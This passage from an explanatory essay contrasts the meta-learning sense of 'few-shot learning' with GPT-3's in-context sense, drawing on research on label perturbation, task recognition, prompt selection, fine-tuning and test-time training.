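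| Is the task new? | The classes are, because researchers kept them out of training | Nobody can guarantee it, and translation is not |

Few-shot learning with fixed weights was already possible four years before GPT-3. Vinyals and colleagues designed Matching Networks to label new classes "without any changes to the network", whereas MAML takes gradient steps on every new task. Whether the weights change therefore doesn't fully separate the two senses of "few-shot", although people often explain the difference that way. For instance, *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes few-shot learning as adapting a model's parameters to a task, and contrasts it with in-context learning, which needs no such updates.

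The training differs much more. Every update in episodic training directly rewards good use of the support set. GPT-3's training gave equal weight to each token it had to predict, whether or not the earlier text contained anything like a demonstration. Some text does, such as a web page that lists a dozen misspelled words with their corrections, and a model that uses the pattern will predict the rest of the list better. Brown and colleagues describe ordinary text as a "natural" source of a broad range of tasks, and contrast this with earlier multi-task training, for which people had to collect the datasets by hand. The drawback is that nobody chose the tasks in ordinary text or has a list of them.

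Without such a list, it is hard to know whether a test task is new. Vinyals and colleagues could set aside some classes and train only on the others. Even then, only the classes were new, since the network had practised sorting items into a few classes throughout its training. Brown and colleagues tried to remove passages that overlapped with their tests from the training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They then compared GPT-3's scores on the full tests with its scores on only the questions that had no detectable overlap, and found little difference for most tests.

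This check is reassuring about leaked answers, but the tasks still weren't new to GPT-3. In the German-to-English test, Brown and colleagues flagged 25% of the examples as possible overlaps. On inspection, they found mostly snippets of news in one language, and no sentences paired with their translations. So GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers. But it had learned to translate during training, as they acknowledge, and removing every test question from the training data would not have changed that.

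Brown and colleagues also invented some tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain, such as unscrambling the letters of a word. These tasks come closer to the older standard, although they were only unlikely to appear in the training text, not deliberately excluded from it.

Labels also work differently. In the image task, "okapi" could be replaced by "class 3", because Matching Networks use labels only to mark which photographs belong together. Words in a prompt have meanings that GPT-3 has learned from other text. For questions with two possible answers, Brown and colleagues therefore used labels such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. For some tasks, they also added an instruction to the demonstrations, so the prompt combined examples, as in few-shot learning, with a description, as in the older zero-shot learning.

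### Five examples or twenty-five

The number before "shot" also changed meaning. In image classification, it is the number of examples per class, so a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 labelled examples. GPT-3's K is the total number of demonstrations in the prompt, whatever their labels. A 5-way 1-shot image task would be few-shot with K = 5 in GPT-3's terms. A one-shot prompt for the same task would show only one of the five classes.

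Setting K = 5 would not exactly reproduce the image task either, because Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from a task's training set, without requiring an equal number from each class. If five classes are equally common, five randomly drawn examples will include all of them about 4% of the time (5!/5⁵).

The older usage was not uniform. Finn and colleagues call counting examples per class "the conventional terminology" for classification, but their sine-wave tests have no classes, so K there is the total number of points taken from the wave. GPT-3's way of counting is similar.

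In one test, GPT-3 saw demonstrations with several made-up words, then had to use a new one in a sentence, given its definition. Brown and colleagues called this both few-shot with respect to the task and one-shot with respect to the word. For the verb "screeg", GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other", which the researchers judged plausible but slightly awkward.

K also doesn't count all the labelled data used to produce a score. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 got 32 demonstrations for each task. For six of the eight, the researchers drew a new set of 32 for every question, so the whole test used far more than 32 labelled examples per task, although each answer depended on only 32. When a dataset had a separate development set, they also used its labelled examples of the same task to try several values of K and keep the best. On miniImageNet,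 by contrast, the validation images come from classes that do not appear in the test.

### Ancestors named in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues wrote that their use of "few-shot learning" was related to the earlier use, because both involve learning from a broad range of tasks and then adapting rapidly to a new one. They cited earlier meta-learning work, including Matching Networks, MAML and RL², and named RL² as the closest to GPT-3 in structure. They also mentioned a 2001 system by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, which, like RL² and GPT-3, adapts through its activations.

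RL² and GPT-3 handled the boundaries between tasks differently during training. Duan and colleagues drew each training problem from a collection they had defined, such as randomly generated mazes. They kept the network's activations through repeated attempts at the same problem and cleared them before the next problem. GPT-3's training sequences were always 2,048 tokens long and often contained several unrelated documents. A special marker separated the documents, but the model could still use text before the marker to predict text after it, and had to learn that the earlier text was irrelevant.

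A prompted language model processes its examples in sequence, so their order can also affect its answer. Dong and colleagues describe this sensitivity as a common problem across models. The basic version of Matching Networks avoids it because its weighted vote is the same whatever the order of the examples.

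## What the shared name has confused

The title of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, invites a short argument:

1. Few-shot learners acquire new tasks from a few examples.
2. GPT-3 is a few-shot learner.
3. Therefore GPT-3 acquires new tasks from a few examples.

The argument uses "few-shot learner" in a different sense in each premise. The first premise uses the sense from earlier research, where the test classes were new because researchers had kept them out of training. The second is true in the GPT-3 paper's sense, which covers any model that works from a few demonstrations in its prompt, even if it only recognises a task it had already learned. The first premise is false in the GPT-3 paper's sense, and the second needs evidence, not just a definition, to support it in the earlier sense. The conclusion may still be true for some tasks, but calling a model a few-shot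 learner doesn't establish it.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues listed this uncertainty among the limitations of their work. At one end of the spectrum they described, the training text contains demonstrations just like those in the test. In between, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of question answering. At the other end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo". They wrote that GPT-3 must have learned translation during training, and that unscrambling words and using made-up words were the tasks it most likely learned from scratch. They added that it is also unclear which skills people learn from scratch.

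Some early readers paid more attention to the possibility that GPT-3 was learning new tasks. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), wrote that GPT-2 had learned common language tasks, whereas GPT-3 had learned how to "learn new tasks from a few examples". In his view, training a large model on varied text had produced meta-learning, although nobody had designed GPT-3 for it. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest for people working on AI safety, put "Meta learning by GPT-3" in the title of its 3 June 2020 issue. Its summary contrasted GPT-3 with MAML and treated the results as evidence that training on diverse text can lead to general reasoning abilities. That inference is much weaker if GPT-3 mostly recognised tasks it had already learned in training.

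The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) had already objected to the framing in late May, in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3 fifty worked arithmetic problems. The blogger argued that if the model had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it should hardly need fifty examples to identify the task as addition.

Suppose a reader is 99% sure that a plus sign means ordinary addition, and the only alternative is a strange rule that gives a different answer to 2% of problems. After 49 examples of ordinary addition, by Bayes' rule, the reader should be about 99.63% sure. A fiftieth example raises that confidence by less than 0.01 percentage points.

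The examples would matter if GPT-3 could learn arbitrary formal systems, including fake versions of arithmetic. nostalgebraist thought this would be remarkable and doubted that Brown and colleagues meant to claim it. The test with made-up words seemed more interesting, but the paper reported only six trials.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it and wrote that the "meta-learning" framing "has caused a lot of confusion", but withdrew some points and admitted wrongly assuming that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice. According to the same discussion, many commenters had disagreed with the view that the few-shot results were confusing and numerically unimpressive. The Alignment Newsletter's author was also puzzled by the fifty examples, but noted that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score, which suggests that some ability to use examples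 grows with model size.

How much an extra example helps also depends on what it rules out. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared two pools of demonstrations for tasks such as naming a person associated with a company. Pairs in the first pool fitted several rules, while pairs in the second pointed more clearly to one. With the same number of demonstrations, models did better with the second pool, and the gap generally grew as the number rose from two to eight. This fits nostalgebraist's point, because further examples of ordinary addition rule out almost nothing.

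### Random and reversed labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models use the pairing of inputs and labels at all. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-3, 16 demonstrations of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Then they replaced each label with a random choice from the task's possible labels. This change would reduce a Matching Network to guessing, because its answer is a weighted sum of the labels in the support set. The language models' performance mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points.

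Other changes lowered accuracy more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences typically lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. So the demonstrations helped largely by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

Min and colleagues concluded that whether the models learned at test time depends on what "learning" means. If it means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples, their results suggested that the models did not learn new tasks. If it includes adapting to the format and the possible answers, they did. There were exceptions to the average results, including a financial dataset on which random labels lowered a model's score by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a fairly mild test, since about half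 of them are correct in a task with two classes.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed all the labels instead, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed labels on more than three quarters of the questions. GPT-3 itself dropped only to about the level of guessing. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions trained further on instructions did not fall below the level of guessing.

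Some larger models can therefore take a rule from the prompt even when it contradicts their training. This rule isn't very new to them, though, because a model that reverses the labels must already be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Stronger evidence from the same research is that large enough models could also do a task with numerical inputs and meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar".

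A mathematical argument also supports recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) modelled the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that a model can then pick up these tasks efficiently from examples in its input, and concluded that the model is identifying a task more than learning it. But the proof covers only tasks in the mixture, so it doesn't show what happens with other tasks.

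### Back to Omniglot

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) returned to handwritten characters in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot characters followed by a query. In their standard set-up, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by storing the labels in its weights, unlike in episodic training.

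The test was a 2-way 4-shot task with characters that the network had never seen. The researchers assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so only the examples in the sequence could reveal the answer. Whether the transformers learned to use those examples depended on the training data:

- In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples. More of these sequences led to better in-context learning.
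- Training on 1,600 characters worked better than training on 100, and both burstiness and a large number of characters were necessary.
- In-context learning also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when its drawings varied more.

Ordinary text is similar in that a rare name tends to recur within one article, and a word can change its meaning with the context. In most of the experiments, networks that got better at using the examples got worse at remembering labels from training. They could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions that words have in natural language.

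Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, failed to learn in context from the same data. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell's LSTM had learned in context in 2001, but its training rewarded adaptation directly.

These experiments connect the two literatures because the transformers passed a few-shot test in the earlier sense, with held-out classes and fixed weights, but without the usual training episodes. However, Chan and colleagues designed the bursty sequences themselves, and their networks were tiny compared with GPT-3. Their experiments show how ordinary text could give rise to in-context learning, but showing what a particular language model does with a given prompt requires other evidence.

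### Newer evidence on learning from a prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tests models on datasets built to be separate from their existing knowledge. The researchers either put the new information in the prompt or fine-tuned the models on it. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, which is hard to explain if a prompt can only retrieve knowledge the model already has.

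In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found internal lists of numbers that represent the task and can transfer it to another copy of the model without the full prompt. These representations condensed the evidence from additional examples, but they became active only at certain tokens. The models therefore gathered information about a task as they read, which is compatible with either learning or recognition.

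Other results show the limits of learning from a prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that even reasoning models such as GPT-5 could not fully apply what they had learned from a prompt to a further task. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can solve realistic problems using new knowledge in the prompt. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% in February 2026, but considerably stronger models have come out since.

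*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby demonstration gives one answer and following the prompt's rule gives another. About a third of the models favoured the copied answer, a few favoured neither, and the rest favoured the answer that fitted the rule. So it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general learn from demonstrations. The word "learning" is also still ambiguous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning an "exciting new type of learning", then explains that the examples activate knowledge already stored in the model.

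### Labelled examples outside the prompt

A prompt with five demonstrations may owe its success to many more labelled examples. Somebody has to choose its wording, and the usual way is to try several versions on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept aside for such choices. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that "few-shot learning" had come to cover three situations:

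- In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the learner also has data from other, related tasks. This is the setting of Matching Networks and MAML.
- In tuned few-shot learning, it has a few training examples and a large validation set from the same task. Perez and colleagues put GPT-3's results here, and argued that this should not count as few-shot learning at all.
- In true few-shot learning, the few examples have to serve for everything, including the choice of prompt.

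They measured the difference in nine related models, including GPT-3 and GPT-2, using simple facts such as Dante's birthplace. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had five labelled examples and about twelve candidate prompts. To choose a prompt without further examples, they used cross-validation. They hid one of the five examples, gave the model the other four and checked the probability it gave to the hidden answer, then repeated this for each example. They also tried a method that predicts each example from the ones before it.

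Prompts chosen in these ways were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt, as measured on held-out examples. The two methods closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Some selected prompts did far worse than average.

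The problem also affects methods that update the weights. When Perez and colleagues chose the settings of one such method, ADAPET, from the few training examples alone, its performance fell by 2% to 10% across eight tasks. They recommended comparing a tuned few-shot method with ordinary training on the same total amount of labelled data, counting the validation set.

### Fine-tuning under the same name

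Within months of the GPT-3 paper, researchers were also using "few-shot" for fine-tuning a language model on a few examples. Schick and Schütze (2020) echoed the GPT-3 paper's title in their own, *It's Not Just Size That Matters: Small Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*. Their method, PET, turns each input into a sentence with a gap. For example, it might add "It was ___" to the end of a restaurant review, where "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative. Gradient updates on 32 labelled examples then train the model to fill the gap correctly.

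PET, with 223 million weights, averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test. GPT-3, which has 785 times as many weights, averaged 71.8. PET also used up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, so the comparison isn't quite even, though Schick and Schütze report that PET can do about as well without them.

Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, compared the procedures on a single model, RoBERTa-large. In these tasks with two classes, the prompt contained 32 demonstrations, and fine-tuning used 32 training examples:

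| | No examples | Demonstrations, fixed weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a gap to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 81.4% | 92.7% |
| Is a sentence subjective? (Subj) | 51.4% | 53.6% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 51.3% | 60.4% | 54.4% | 69.1% |

The label "32 examples, few-shot" fits every column but the first, yet the results on Subj range from barely above guessing to 91.2%. Fine-tuning has an advantage here because RoBERTa-large is small, and Gao and colleagues suspected that small models can't make good use of demonstrations. They also used another 32 labelled examples to choose the fine-tuning settings, keeping this validation set as small as the training set because a larger one would have defeated the aim of learning from little data.

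By 2021, the new usage was affecting descriptions of the earlier research. *Revisiting Self-Training for Few-Shot Learning of Language Model* (2021) equates few-shot learning of language models with fine-tuning on less labelled data. It describes meta-learning as training on auxiliary tasks followed by fine-tuning, and cites the papers on Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and MAML as examples, though only MAML fits that description.

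Test-time training combines the two procedures. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, make small practice tasks from an ordinary few-shot prompt. Each demonstration in turn becomes the query, with the others as its examples. After a few gradient updates on these tasks, the model answers the real question. The updates change only a small set of task-specific weights added to the model. The practice tasks closely resemble the episodes of Vinyals and colleagues, except that they all come from a single prompt.

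On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, ten demonstrations gave 50.5% accuracy with fixed weights, and test-time training on the same kind of prompt gave 57.8%. The gain was larger on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where the solver sees how a few coloured grids change and must work out the result for the next one. A small model already trained on similar puzzles solved 5% of a sample without test-time training and 29% with it.

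*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, describes test-time training as a dominant approach among systems based on language models. A year later, the central theme was the "refinement loop", which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) defines as repeatedly improving a program or a model with feedback. Under this definition, the weights may change but don't have to. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system combining different models scored 94.5% on the original puzzles and 72.9% on their successor, ARC-AGI-2.

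Systems may soon update their weights for some requests and not for others. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) argues that systems should decide for themselves when to use test-time training, which kind to use, and when to answer with their original weights.

### Questions to ask about a "few-shot" claim

Suppose a company announces that its model learned to sort customer complaints into five departments from five examples. Several questions would help to establish what it means:

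- Did the model get five examples in total, or five for each department, which would make 25?
- How many other labelled complaints did the company use to choose the prompt and the settings? If it used 500, a fair comparison is an ordinary classifier trained on all 505.
- Did the weights change, and if so, did the company keep the new weights or discard them after the task?
- What had the model already learned? Complaints about late deliveries are common on the web, but a department's private rules for handling them probably aren't.
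- How well does the model do without any examples, and what happens if somebody swaps two departments' labels in the prompt? If its answers stay the same, it is probably relying on what the department names already meant to it.
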